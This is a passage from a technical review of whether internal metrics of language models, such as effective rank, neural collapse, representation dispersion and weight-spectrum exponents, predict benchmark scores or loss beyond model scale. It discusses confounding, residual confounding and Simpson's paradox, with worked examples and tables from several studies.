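Mertens and colleagues also converted these leftover differences into equivalent amounts of compute. Among the major developers' models, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was equivalent to a 41-fold difference in compute. They estimate that ten times more compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, so 41 times more would raise them by about 1.27. Two models with the same developer, release period and training compute could therefore differ enough for one to score 30% and the other 60%.

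### Data quality and distillation

Some of this variation comes from differences between developers' methods. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, described these differences with a simple formula. They took benchmark scores for 77 base models (models without post-training) from 21 families and combined the scores into a few capability measures. For a model in family f, they proposed that

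capability ≈ θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f,

where the slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f are specific to the family. Within a family, log compute explained over 90% of the variance in their main capability measure. Across families, the same compute bought different amounts of capability.

A metric could therefore predict scores at equal compute just by distinguishing one model family from another. Suppose one developer uses cleaner data, which raises its models' scores, and a different batch size, which can change effective rank, as Kulkarni and colleagues showed. Effective rank would then separate that developer's models from everyone else's, so it would correlate with scores even though it had nothing to do with the models' ability.

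Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, measured how much such design choices improve predictions. They collected 92 base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, excluding mixture-of-experts models. They compared a predictor that used only parameter count and training tokens with one that could also use architecture, training data mix and features of text the models generated. The additional features reduced the average error on held-out models for every benchmark, by 3% to 28%.

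These percentages are relative reductions in error. The largest was on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the average error fell from 9.51 to 6.85 percentage points. On MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt, it fell from 3.97 to 3.54. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers selected features by how much each one reduced the error on the same 92 models.

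Data mattered more than the parts of the architecture unrelated to scale. Models whose training data was more than about 20 to 25% code did better on a programming benchmark but worse on several language tasks. A tester who has time to document only one thing besides parameters and tokens should probably document the mix of training data.

Many developers do not publish that mix, so Liu and colleagues estimated it. They had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts without a prompt and sorted these into categories such as web pages, books and code. Where the true mix was known, the share of web-like text had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web pages in the training data. This makes the estimate a useful control when the true mix is unknown. The result also suggests that an internal metric could predict scores because it reflects the training data. Such a metric would help an outside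 evaluator who doesn't know the mix, but not the developer who chose it.

Compute is a misleading control for distilled models, because a figure calculated from the smaller model's parameters and training tokens leaves out the compute that went into its teacher. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's models used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers' models, while DeepSeek's used it 2.3 times as efficiently. They list teacher models and high-quality data among the possible reasons for such advantages. Microsoft trained its Phi models on synthetic text, which may explain much of the gap.

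Developers don't always disclose distillation either. Li looked for signs of it by checking how often two models give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact. Models that share weights did so on 30 to 55% of the questions that both got wrong, whereas the median for models from different companies was zero. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched four other developers' models on 36 to 50%, which Li considers consistent with heavy training on their outputs. The counts of shared errors are often small, so this method is better for flagging models to analyse separately than for proving where they came from.

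### Post-training

Controlling for size does not control for post-training, which can change scores greatly without adding parameters. On the literary and linguistic questions of *The LALA Benchmark*, human markers gave the base version of DeepSeek V3 2.7% and the post-trained version 40.5%. The figures for Ministral 3 14B were 2.5% and 34.9%. The DeepSeek base model has 671 billion parameters, yet it scored below Llama 3.2 3B Instruct. The gap between base and post-trained models partly reflects test conditions, since the base models had shorter output limits and different prompt formats.

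If post-training shifts the metric as well as the capability scores, a sample that mixes base and post-trained models will show a correlation that size cannot explain. If it shifts only the scores, it adds noise to them and can hide a real relation. Comparing only base models avoids both problems, while comparing only post-trained models avoids them less fully because developers do very different amounts of post-training.

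Some researchers may want to use a metric computed on a base model to predict the score of the post-trained version. If developers put more post-training effort into their most promising base models, that effort is a mediator between the metric and the score, and holding it constant would remove part of what the metric predicts.

### Why loss is a stricter control than size

Ruan and colleagues give a common formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

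L(N, D) = a/N^α + b/D^β + e.

Researchers fit the constants a, b, α, β and e to models trained with one recipe, and the constants change when the data or architecture improves. A model's measured loss therefore reflects its parameter count, its number of training tokens and much of its recipe. If a metric still correlates with benchmark scores among models of equal loss, it must capture something about answering benchmark questions that average next-word prediction does not.

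Suppose that model size and training tokens account for 80% of the variance in loss, and the training recipe for the other 20%. Suppose also that the metric and the score both measure loss with independent noise, each correlating with it at 0.95 in absolute value. They will then correlate with each other at 0.90. Adjusting for size and tokens reduces this to 0.65, and adjusting for loss reduces it to zero. The metric would easily pass a test that controls for scale, but it would not improve the predictions of an evaluator who had already measured loss.

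A metric that stops predicting capability once loss is controlled for may still affect capability. If wider use of the available directions improves capability by improving prediction, loss is the mediator, and controlling for it hides the effect. It makes sense to control for loss when deciding whether to compute the metric, but not when deciding whether changing the metric would change capability.

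Studies should control for loss in addition to size and tokens, not instead of them. Among models with equal loss, the smaller ones must have had more text or a better training recipe. Size and recipe quality are then negatively related within that group, even if they are unrelated in general. A metric that tracks only width could therefore correlate with scores through the recipe, a problem statisticians call collider bias.

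Loss per token is not comparable between models that split text into tokens differently, so testers should instead divide the total loss by the number of bytes of text. Post-training can raise a model's loss on ordinary text while improving its capability scores, so loss is a better control among base models. A study that uses loss as its capability score cannot also hold loss constant.

### Residual confounding

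If a researcher's measure of scale is noisy, adjusting for it removes only some of the influence of scale. The influence that remains is called residual confounding.

In the earlier case, a metric and a score correlate at 0.81 only because each correlates with scale at 0.9. Adjusting for a perfect measure of scale brings their correlation to zero. If the tester has only an estimate of scale, with random errors, and it shares 80% of its variance with the true value, the adjusted correlation is 0.46. Even if the estimate shares 91%, the adjusted correlation is 0.28, which would be statistically significant in a sample of just over 50 models. Collecting more models doesn't help, because the adjusted correlation settles at 0.28 rather than zero.

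Assuming the wrong shape for the relation between scale and scores can have the same effect, even when the parameter and token counts are exact. Liu and colleagues also predicted scores with a log-linear function of parameters and tokens. On MMLU with five worked examples, its average error was 8.39 points, compared with 3.97 for a more flexible method that used decision trees and the same two variables. A researcher who adjusted with the log-linear function could leave a lot of the effect of scale in the remainder. But the trees may also have done better by identifying model families. Some families train every model size on the same number of tokens, so an exact token count can reveal the family and its training recipe.

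The effect of size also varies from one group of models to another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. They let the slope between log size and score vary by benchmark, architecture, contributor and type of tuning. To measure how stable the slope was, they divided the square of the average slope by the sum of that square and the variance of the slopes. The result was 0.53, which means that the standard deviation of the slopes was nearly as large as their average. Using one slope to correct for size across all models and benchmarks would therefore correct too much in some cases and too little in others. The slope was much more stable when they replaced raw scores with a general ability factor estimated from the models' individual answers, which raised the ratio to 0.97.

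### Closed models and guessed sizes

Residual confounding is hardest to avoid in closed models, because their developers rarely publish parameter counts. Li's factual questions provide one way to estimate these counts. A model has to store obscure facts in its weights, so larger models generally recall more of them. Li fitted a line relating accuracy to log parameter count on 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, then used the line to estimate the size of closed models from their accuracy.

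The line has an R² of 0.91, the same as in the better case above. The 90% prediction band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but much less useful for comparing leading models whose sizes may differ by only a factor of two or three.

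The errors are also systematic. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus are 892 billion parameters for version 4.5, 1.3 trillion for 4.6, 538 billion for 4.7 and 236 billion for 4.8. Li attributes the decline to the later versions refusing to answer more often, not to shrinking models. The estimate for Nemotron-70B, which had heavy post-training, was about 490 billion. Controlling for these estimates would therefore bring differences in post-training into the analysis.

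Using factual recall to control for size also causes a problem when the outcome is a benchmark score, because recall is itself a capability. A model that has learned unusually well for its size will get an inflated size estimate. Adjusting for that estimate could remove some of the ability the metric is supposed to predict and still leave some of the true effect of size. The estimate is better used as a rival predictor, since an outsider can obtain it by asking a closed model questions.

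*The LALA Benchmark* shows that a correlation between size and score can depend on a few guessed sizes. It reports a statistically significant correlation of 0.56 (p = 0.019), but this includes three closed models whose sizes were guessed and which had the three highest scores. Among the 14 open-weight models, size did not correlate significantly with any measure of answer quality. People tend to guess that a strong model is large, and a size guessed that way partly reflects the model's performance.

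This doesn't show that size is irrelevant among the open-weight models. With 14 models, a Pearson correlation must exceed about 0.53 to be significant at the 5% level, so the two analyses could have produced quite similar correlations. The open-weight group also includes the two base models, which scored very low. When testing whether a metric adds information beyond scale, it is safest to leave closed models out of the main analysis. Testers who include them should repeat the analysis with sizes from both ends of the plausible range and report how much the result changes.

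### Scale in the benchmark scores

Benchmark scores correlate with one another partly because of scale. A metric's correlations with ten benchmarks can therefore largely reflect one relation with model size, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, estimated the size of this shared component using 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning and language problems. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of subtasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted an S-shaped curve to each subtask, predicting accuracy from log parameter count with a floor at the level of random guessing. The average correlation between the residuals from these curves was lower, at 0.48.

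The remaining 0.48 may not be general ability. Kearns removed only the effect of parameter count, so differences in training tokens, data and post-training still affect the scores. The leaderboard also includes many modified copies of a few base models, as Hardy and colleagues point out, so the sample contains far fewer than 4,395 independent models.

Kearns also argues that the main factor behind the raw scores, which accounts for 72% of their shared variance, is partly a proxy for size. Log parameter count explains 47% of the variance in that factor. When the statistical model includes both size and an S-shaped relation to scores, two factors replace the main one, accounting for 41% and 36%. But the split is almost the same, at 41% and 37%, when the model includes the S-shaped relation without size, so that relation seems to be responsible for the split. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better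 evidence of a shared size component.

How much confounding to expect depends on the subtask. Size explained 52% of the variance on "Ruin names", which involves humorous edits to the names of artists and films, but only 12% on "Web of lies", a puzzle about who is telling the truth. Suppose a metric correlates with log parameter count at 0.9 and has no other link to capability. It would correlate at about 0.65 with scores on "Ruin names" and about 0.31 with scores on "Web of lies". Parameter count alone could therefore explain a correlation of 0.6 on "Ruin names", but not on "Web of lies".

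## Comparing models of the same size

If all the models being compared have the same number of parameters, parameter count cannot explain differences in their scores. Adjusting for size statistically is less direct because it assumes a relation between size and score, and if that assumption is wrong, part of the effect of size remains. Models with the same width and depth also have the same maximum effective rank, which removes most of the artefacts that come from a metric's formula.

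Noise is a bigger problem when comparing models of the same size, because they differ less in ability than models of different sizes. Suppose the true scores of same-size models have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a 1,000-question benchmark adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A metric that correlates with true ability at 0.7 would then correlate with the measured scores at only 0.55. Loss is less noisy because it averages over every token in a large body of text, which is one reason to use it as the capability score in same-size tests.

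### Ways to obtain models of equal size

The cleanest method is to train one model many times with different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training text. The developer's choices are identical in every run, so none of them can be a confounder. But the runs usually get similar scores, so a study needs many runs.

Researchers can produce larger differences by changing the data mix, the batch size, the weight decay or the learning rate (how far each update moves the weights). Any of these can affect both the metric and the score, so they have to be recorded and adjusted for.

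Changing the number of training tokens also produces large differences, but that number is part of scale. A metric that correlates with scores among such models may only be measuring how long each one was trained. Checkpoints from a single training run have the same problem, since later ones were trained on more text.

### Effective rank in 108 small models

Kulkarni and colleagues varied the training settings at six fixed sizes: 4, 8, 16, 28, 40 and 75 million parameters, not counting embeddings. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open model family, and all have six layers, with widths from 64 to 768. They were trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, which took about 3,000 GPU-hours.

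At each size, the baseline run used 8 billion tokens, batches of 32 sequences and a weight decay of 0.1. The researchers also tried batches of up to 512 sequences, weight decays of 0.01 and 0.5, learning rates ten times higher and lower, different final learning rates, and up to 128 billion tokens. They count 18 variants per size, but the baseline appears in all five groups, so there may be only 14 distinct settings per size, or 84 in total.

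The table compares three of their metrics with loss on text from the Pile. Lower loss is better, so a negative correlation means that models with a higher value of the metric tended to do better. The residual rows correlate the metric with the actual loss minus the loss predicted from size and tokens. The prediction comes from a straight-line fit in one row and the curved scaling-law formula in the other. The partial correlation removes the effect of all the training settings. The last row shows how much the share of variance explained in held-out models changes when the metric is added to size, tokens and compute as a predictor.

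| Statistic | Effective rank, unembedding matrix | Effective rank, final-layer representations | Isotropy, unembedding matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Spearman correlation | −0.699 | 0.773 | −0.241 |
| Linear residual | −0.209 | −0.008 | −0.155 |
| Scaling-law residual | −0.724 | 0.729 | −0.333 |
| Partial correlation | −0.130 | −0.122 | −0.280 |
| Added predictive power (ΔR²) | −0.003 | 0.009 | 0.029 |

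The effective rank of the unembedding matrix has a strong raw correlation of −0.699, but its partial correlation is only −0.130, which is not statistically significant. The ΔR² is slightly negative, so adding effective rank made predictions for held-out models marginally worse. Another table in the same paper gives the partial correlation as −0.261, which would be significant with 108 models but would still account for only about 7% of the remaining variation in rank order.

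For the final-layer representations, the raw correlation has the opposite sign, so higher effective rank went with worse loss. Width may explain this. The researchers divide the unembedding matrix's effective rank by its largest possible value, and if they did the same here, wider models could score lower because their rank would be divided by a larger number. The linear control reduces the correlation from 0.773 to −0.008, which suggests that nearly all of it came from scale.

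Isotropy measures how evenly the unembedding vectors spread across directions. Of the five metrics in the study, it had the weakest raw correlation but the strongest partial correlation and the highest ΔR², so screening by raw correlation would have eliminated it first. It is still a weak predictor. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, its partial correlation was −0.162 and no longer significant.

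### Why the two corrections for size disagree

The unembedding matrix's effective rank correlates at −0.724 with the scaling-law residuals and −0.209 with the linear ones, although both methods are supposed to remove the effects of size and token budget from the loss. Kulkarni and colleagues interpret the scaling-law correlations as showing that the metrics capture variation in loss that size and token budget don't explain. If so, the training settings would have to explain most of that variation, because the partial correlations are weak.

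Alternatively, the scaling-law curve may have fitted badly and left much of the size effect in the residuals. For all five metrics, the correlation with the residuals is within 0.1 of the raw correlation, as expected if the residuals still mostly reflected the original loss. The final-layer result is the most suspicious. The effective rank of the final-layer representations varies little with the training settings, so most of its variation probably comes from size. It is very unlikely to correlate at 0.729 with residuals free of any size effect.

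Correlating the scaling-law residuals with parameter count would test this. A correlation near zero would support the researchers' interpretation, while a strongly negative one would mean the curve had not removed the effect of size.

That check would not work for the linear residuals, because linear regression makes its residuals uncorrelated with the variables it uses, even when a straight line fits badly. Loss usually falls steeply among the smallest models and then flattens, so a line fitted to raw parameter count would leave positive residuals at both ends of the size range and negative ones in the middle. Comparing the average residual at each of the six sizes would reveal this pattern. If it is there, the −0.209 is unreliable too.

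### The correlation within each size

The paper also gives correlations between effective rank and loss within each size, which need no correction for parameter count.

| Correlation with loss | 4M | 8M | 16M | 28M | 40M | 75M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | −0.659 | −0.695 | −0.657 | −0.610 | −0.707 | −0.620 |
| Partial | 0.024 | −0.046 | −0.244 | −0.225 | −0.256 | −0.483 |

Effective rank correlates with loss about as strongly among models of equal size as in the full set, so parameter count cannot fully explain the raw correlation of −0.699. But most of the correlation disappears when the researchers adjust for training settings, including the token budget. Comparing models of the same size is therefore not enough to rule out confounding.

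The paper marks only the 75M partial correlation as significant, and even that is doubtful. With 18 models, a plain correlation has to exceed 0.468 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and −0.483 just passes. After adjusting for four or five settings, the threshold rises to about 0.53 or 0.55, so −0.483 falls short. Kulkarni and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few models.

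However, the partial correlation tends to get stronger as the models get larger. The researchers suggest that batches were more often too large for the smallest models, and that these oversized batches kept effective rank high while making loss worse. If so, effective rank might be more informative in larger models. The study cannot rule this out for a model with 7 billion parameters, which is more than 90 times the size of the largest model tested.

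### Training settings as confounders

The next table shows how each setting affected the unembedding matrix's effective rank and the loss.

| Change in training | Effective rank | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Rises | Improves, then gets worse |
| Stronger weight decay | Rises | Gets worse in the smallest models, can improve in larger ones |
| Different learning rate | Changes little | Changes a lot, in a direction that depends on model size |
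| Higher final learning rate | Rises | Gets worse |
| More tokens | Rises | Improves |

Whether effective rank predicts loss therefore depends on which settings a study varies. A higher effective rank would go with worse loss among models that differ only in their final learning rate, but with better loss among models like those in the last row. As a result, models with 28 million parameters and a loss near 5 ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum effective rank.

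Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that common tokens dominate the updates from small batches and push the rows of the unembedding matrix in similar directions. The number of updates may also matter. With 8 billion tokens, a batch size of 512 allows one-sixteenth as many updates as a batch size of 32. The matrix starts out random, with a high effective rank, so some of the models with high rank and poor loss may have changed less from their initial state.

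The token result is also confounded. To limit training time, the researchers increased the batch size along with the token budget, from 32 for 8 billion tokens to 512 for 128 billion. Larger batches raise effective rank by themselves, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the extra tokens.

Design choices can also change effective rank without a matching change in loss. Using the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end raised effective rank at all three sizes tested, but improved loss only in the 75M model. Changing the training text had a large effect on loss but little effect on effective rank. A 28M model trained on C4, a collection of web pages, had an effective rank of 75.0% and a loss of 6.64, compared with 74.4% and 4.97 for one trained on the Pile. If both losses were measured on text from the Pile, effective rank did not reflect a large difference in how well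 the models predict that text.

Effective rank may be more useful for predicting how much quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, will degrade a model. The smallest models trained with weak weight decay had good loss and very low effective rank, and quantization made them much worse. Across all 108 models, effective rank had a statistically significant partial correlation of −0.210 with loss after quantization. But it raised R² by only 0.006, so the metric seems to help mainly in extreme cases.

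### The 14-million-parameter Pythia model

The earlier comparison between Pythia-14M and its OLMo copy is also a same-size test, but with only one model of each kind. The copy showed no saturation, the late decline seen in small Pythia models. The only design difference is that Pythia runs its attention and feed-forward steps in parallel on the same input, while the copy runs them one after the other.

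The version that Kulkarni and colleagues trained on fewer tokens showed that a low effective rank is not enough to cause saturation. But effective rank fell gradually in that model and abruptly in Pythia, so a sudden collapse could still contribute to the decline, or another instability could cause both the collapse and the decline. Pythia's unembedding matrix also had a much larger top singular value, which fits the second explanation. Settling the question would require changing effective rank directly while keeping the rest of training the same.

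The researchers recommend against stopping a training run early just because effective rank is falling, since some of their best models had a fairly low effective rank.

### Metrics that track loss across random seeds

Some internal metrics track loss even among models with the same size and training settings. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, trained 230 language models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of short children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They tested whether language models develop neural collapse, a pattern first seen in image classifiers. In this pattern, the final-layer vectors for each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages spread evenly apart.

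In a language model, each vocabulary token can serve as a class. The class for "dog" contains the final-layer vectors from every context in which "dog" comes next. Across the 230 models, several measures of neural collapse improved with size and training, as did loss, so scale could have produced the correlations between those measures and loss.

To control for model size, Wu and Papyan compared 21 models with the same architecture (two layers and a width of 768) that differed only in the random order of their training data. For each property, they calculated the share of variance in loss that it explained (R²). They then shuffled the pairings between models and losses 10,000 times to see how often chance alone produced an equally strong relation.

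| Property measured | R² with loss | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of each class around its average | 0.192 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths of the class averages | 0.026 | 0.4870 |
| Equal angles between the class averages | 0.219 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread of the class averages over a sphere | 0.488 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment of class averages with unembedding vectors | 0.322 | 0.0063 |
| Evenness of that alignment across tokens | 0.00004 | 0.9784 |
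| Agreement between the model's prediction and the nearest class average | 0.490 | 0.0001 |

The two highest R² values correspond to correlations of about 0.70 in magnitude, though R² doesn't show whether they are positive or negative. Neither parameter count nor any chosen setting can explain them. With seven properties tested, one or two of the weaker results could be due to chance, but three remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

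Comparing models of different sizes can hide a relation between a metric and loss as well as create one, as the two alignment measures show. Evenness of alignment correlated with loss across sizes but explained essentially none of the variation in loss among the 21 same-size copies, which is what confounding by size would produce. Average alignment had a negligible relation with loss across sizes but explained 32% of the variation among the copies.

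This is good evidence that an internal metric can carry information beyond scale, but it comes from a single small architecture after one pass through the training data. Models that differ only in their seed usually have similar losses, so the half of the variation that the metric explains may be very small in absolute terms. The correlation also doesn't show that neural collapse improves prediction, because a favourable data order could cause both.

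These metrics would be an odd choice for predicting loss in practice. Calculating the class averages requires knowing which token came next throughout the training text. An evaluator with that information could measure loss directly, with less work.

### Choosing which model to fine-tune

Loss itself can be a poor guide to other capabilities when models of the same size are trained differently. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (2025) compares 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model trained with different settings, such as the objective or the data. The task is to predict which of two versions will perform better after fine-tuning, here meaning further training on example answers.

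Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. The study found that lower perplexity was a misleading basis for choosing among these versions, although perplexity tracks performance well when models differ in size.

Differences in the training objective could be part of the reason. A version trained only on next-token prediction should have better perplexity than one trained partly on another task, but it might not do better on the fine-tuned tasks. Comparing only versions with the same objective would show how much perplexity helps a developer who already knows how each version was trained.

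The study also introduces new indicators that reduce the error rate in picking the better version by more than half. How good that is depends on the original error rate. If a method picked the wrong version in 60% of pairs, halving its error rate would bring it down to 30%, but choosing at random would already bring it down to 50%.

Kulkarni and colleagues similarly found that, in their much smaller models, neither effective rank nor the earlier loss reliably predicted the result of fine-tuning on Python code.

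### Comparing texts within one model

A study can hold parameter count fixed by examining a single model, but then it can't show whether a metric predicts differences between models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* that models whose representations are more spread out tend to have lower perplexity. They measure dispersion as the average cosine distance between the final-layer vectors of different texts, which is 0 when all the vectors point the same way.

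Their main experiment compares different texts within a single model. They ran 100,000 text segments through a model, sorted the segments by perplexity and grouped them into bins. The bins that the model predicted well had higher dispersion. They repeated this with ten models from several developers and found the same pattern. Each correlation can help identify which texts that model will find difficult, but it can't show that a model with higher dispersion is better than another.

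The paper's figures show that a pattern found across texts can fail badly when used to compare models. On the reading test QuAIL, correct answers went with higher dispersion within each model. But questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly had a dispersion of 0.089, while questions that the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B got wrong had a dispersion of 0.188. Anyone comparing the two models by dispersion would expect the smaller one to do better.

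Even within one model, the subject of the questions could be a confounder. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if a model's mistakes cluster in a few of them, the questions it gets wrong will have lower dispersion because they resemble each other. Comparing right and wrong answers within each subject would test this.

Kulkarni and colleagues compared 108 models on a closely related metric, the average cosine similarity of final-layer representations, which is 1 minus the average cosine distance. Higher similarity was associated with worse loss (correlation 0.388), consistent with the dispersion result. After adjusting for the training settings, the correlation was −0.033. In these small models, then, dispersion adds almost no information about loss once the training settings are known.

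### Dispersion as a way to choose between models

Li and colleagues compare models in one part of their paper, but with a different metric, the "dispersion gap". They compute it from the rows of the unembedding matrix, without any text. For mathematics, it is the average distance between digit tokens plus the average distance between digits and everyday words.

The metric was computed for variants of Qwen, Alibaba's model family. The table uses straight-line distances and gives accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

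| Model | Dispersion gap | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.13 | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 2.59 | 49.8% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 2.64 | 83.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.43 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 2.09 | 55.4% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.15 | 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.15 | 55.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 2.21 | 93.9% |

The metric puts the models in the correct order within each size. The paper states that the overall Spearman correlation exceeds 0.95, but the correlation calculated from its figures for these eight models is only about 0.43. With cosine distance, it is about 0.15. The metric therefore seems to work only for comparing models of the same size, which is how the researchers recommend using it.

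The correct order within each size is also weaker evidence than a set of independent comparisons would be, because it largely repeats the same one: the general model, then the version with extra mathematical training, then the one distilled from a stronger reasoning model. Extra training on mathematics could change both the digit vectors and the scores without one change causing the other. The increase in the gap is also a poor guide to the increase in accuracy. From the general to the mathematical 7B model, the gap rises by 0.66 and accuracy by about 6 points. From the mathematical to the distilled model, the gap rises by only 0.05 and accuracy by 37 points.

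In a second test, Li and colleagues followed 30 checkpoints from one training run of OLMo-7B. The dispersion gap had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 0.95 with accuracy on the programming test HumanEval. Every checkpoint has the same number of parameters, but the later ones have trained on more tokens. Anything that rises steadily during training, including the number of training steps, would correlate with the scores. Comparing the gap's correlations with those of the step number would show whether the gap tracks more than progress through the run.

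### Changing dispersion during training

The strongest evidence that dispersion matters comes from experiments that changed it without changing the model's size. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an older model with 117 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. In one experiment they added a term to the training objective that pushed representations apart, and in another they added a term that pulled them together. At the learning rate that worked best, the model trained without either term reached a perplexity of 83.0 after 1,000 updates. Pushing representations apart reduced this to 82.0, while pulling them together raised it to 101.7.

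The improvement is small, and the researchers used validation results to choose the strength of the added term from 11 options. The deterioration is much larger, but almost any strong extra training objective might interfere with learning to predict text. Applying an equally strong penalty to an unrelated property would show how much of the deterioration came from the loss of dispersion. The models were also very early in training, so the effect might shrink or disappear in fully trained ones.

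## Comparing models within a family and across families

A within-family test compares models that one developer built in the same way, so it controls for architecture, training data and most of the training recipe, but not for scale. These models usually differ in size more than in anything else, so any metric that changes steadily with size will correlate with their scores. Diff-eRank correlated with scores in the OPT family, where parameter count ranked the models just as well.

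Testing more families does not solve this problem. If a metric and a score both rise with size in ten families, all ten correlations will be positive, and size could explain every one. The repetition shows only that the pattern is not specific to one developer's training recipe. Families are also small, so a metric can rank the models in one correctly by chance. The probability is one in six for three models and one in 24 for four.

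### A reversal worked by hand

Pooling several families brings back the differences in recipe, and these can reverse a correlation. Suppose two developers each release three models.

| Model | Metric | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 40 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 50 |
| A3 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 30 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 40 |
| B3 | 0.8 | 50 |

Within each family the points lie on a rising straight line, so the correlation is +1. Across all six models, the average metric is 0.5 and the average score is 45. If we multiply each model's two deviations from these averages and add the products, we get −2. The squared deviations sum to 0.28 for the metric and 550 for the score, so the pooled correlation is −2/√(0.28 × 550), or −0.16.

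The −2 is the sum of +4 from differences within the families and −6 from the difference between the families' averages. The second part is negative because family B has the higher metric and the lower scores. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. Both correlations are correct, but a higher value of the metric is a reason to prefer one model over another only within family A, for example, and not when choosing between A3 and B1.

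Now suppose that the models in each family have 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters. Each tripling of size goes with an increase of 0.1 in the metric and 10 points in the score, so the correlation of +1 within each family may be due to size. No calculation on these six models can separate the effect of size from that of the metric. A second 3-billion-parameter model in family A with a metric of 0.4 would help, because it should score 50 if the score depends only on size and 60 if it depends only on the metric.

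### Weight spectra and a contest post-mortem

A well-documented reversal of this kind involves metrics computed from weight matrices. The spectrum of a matrix W is a histogram of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values. In a random matrix, these eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training usually produces a heavy tail, with a few eigenvalues far larger than the rest.

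Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, distinguish "scale" metrics from "shape" metrics of these spectra. Scale here means the size of the weights, not of the model, so "magnitude metric" is a less confusing name. Their main magnitude metric is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, averaged over layers because a sum would grow with the number of layers.

Their main shape metric is the power-law exponent α. They fit the tail of each spectrum with a density proportional to x^(−α), where x is the eigenvalue's size, then average α over layers. Eigenvalues twice as large are a quarter as common if α is 2 and a sixteenth as common if α is 4, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Multiplying a matrix by a constant changes its largest eigenvalue but not its α.

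Two theories predict how these metrics should relate to accuracy on new data. Classical learning theory bounds the error of networks with small weights, which suggests that models with a smaller largest eigenvalue should be more accurate. According to Martin and Mahoney's own theory, heavy-tailed self-regularisation, training builds correlations into the weights that make the tail heavier, so a smaller α should go with a better model.

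They tested both on about 150 image classifiers from a 2020 contest to predict how accurately models classify unseen images. The organisers had sorted the models into subgroups of equal depth. Models within a subgroup differed mainly in batch size, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The table covers the models that classify house numbers. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that the metric and accuracy put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

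| Subgroup | τ, largest eigenvalue and accuracy | τ, α and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 layers | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| 10 layers, one batch size | 0.47 | −0.87 |
| 10 layers, several batch sizes | 0.60 | −0.67 |
| 13 layers | 0.01 | −0.74 |
| Trend in the pooled models | Negative | Positive |

Both trends reverse when Martin and Mahoney pool models of different depths. The largest eigenvalue agrees with classical theory only in the pooled data, while α agrees with their own theory only when they analyze each depth separately. Neither trend reversed in the contest's other task, which used small photographs of objects.

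The house-number subgroups fix depth and width and vary the training settings, whereas a language-model family fixes the settings and varies size. Model size therefore cannot explain the results within a subgroup, but the settings could. Batch size, for example, might change both α and accuracy, as it changes both effective rank and loss in small language models. The τ of −0.87 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because that subgroup's settings allow only six combinations.

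Martin and Mahoney conclude that magnitude metrics capture coarse differences in architecture, while shape metrics capture the effects of training settings. They also argue that their earlier metric AlphaHat, which averages α × log(largest eigenvalue) over layers, succeeded because it multiplies the two. AlphaHat removes the reversal among the house-number models, where its average τ within subgroups is −0.53. But among the photograph models its average τ is 0.11, and in one subgroup it reaches 0.70 in the wrong direction. They think many of those models were overtrained, which may be right, but an evaluator with only the weights would not know it.

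They seem right to draw no causal conclusions from either level, since the data alone cannot show which association is spurious. In practice, α works for one kind of comparison and the largest eigenvalue for another, and a tester who picks the better metric for each group after seeing the scores will nearly always find one that appears to predict capability.

In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to transformers. They trained 360 translation models that varied in size, amount of data and training settings, and added 51 published models from eight families. Shape metrics predicted model quality better than magnitude metrics did.

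They also point out that many older metrics predict the gap between training and test error instead of test error itself. A model with 20% training error and an 8-point gap has 28% test error, while one with 30% training error and a 5-point gap has 35% test error, so the model with the smaller gap is worse. This matters more for language models, which rarely fit their training text perfectly, than for image classifiers, which often do.

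### A quality measure from the final layer

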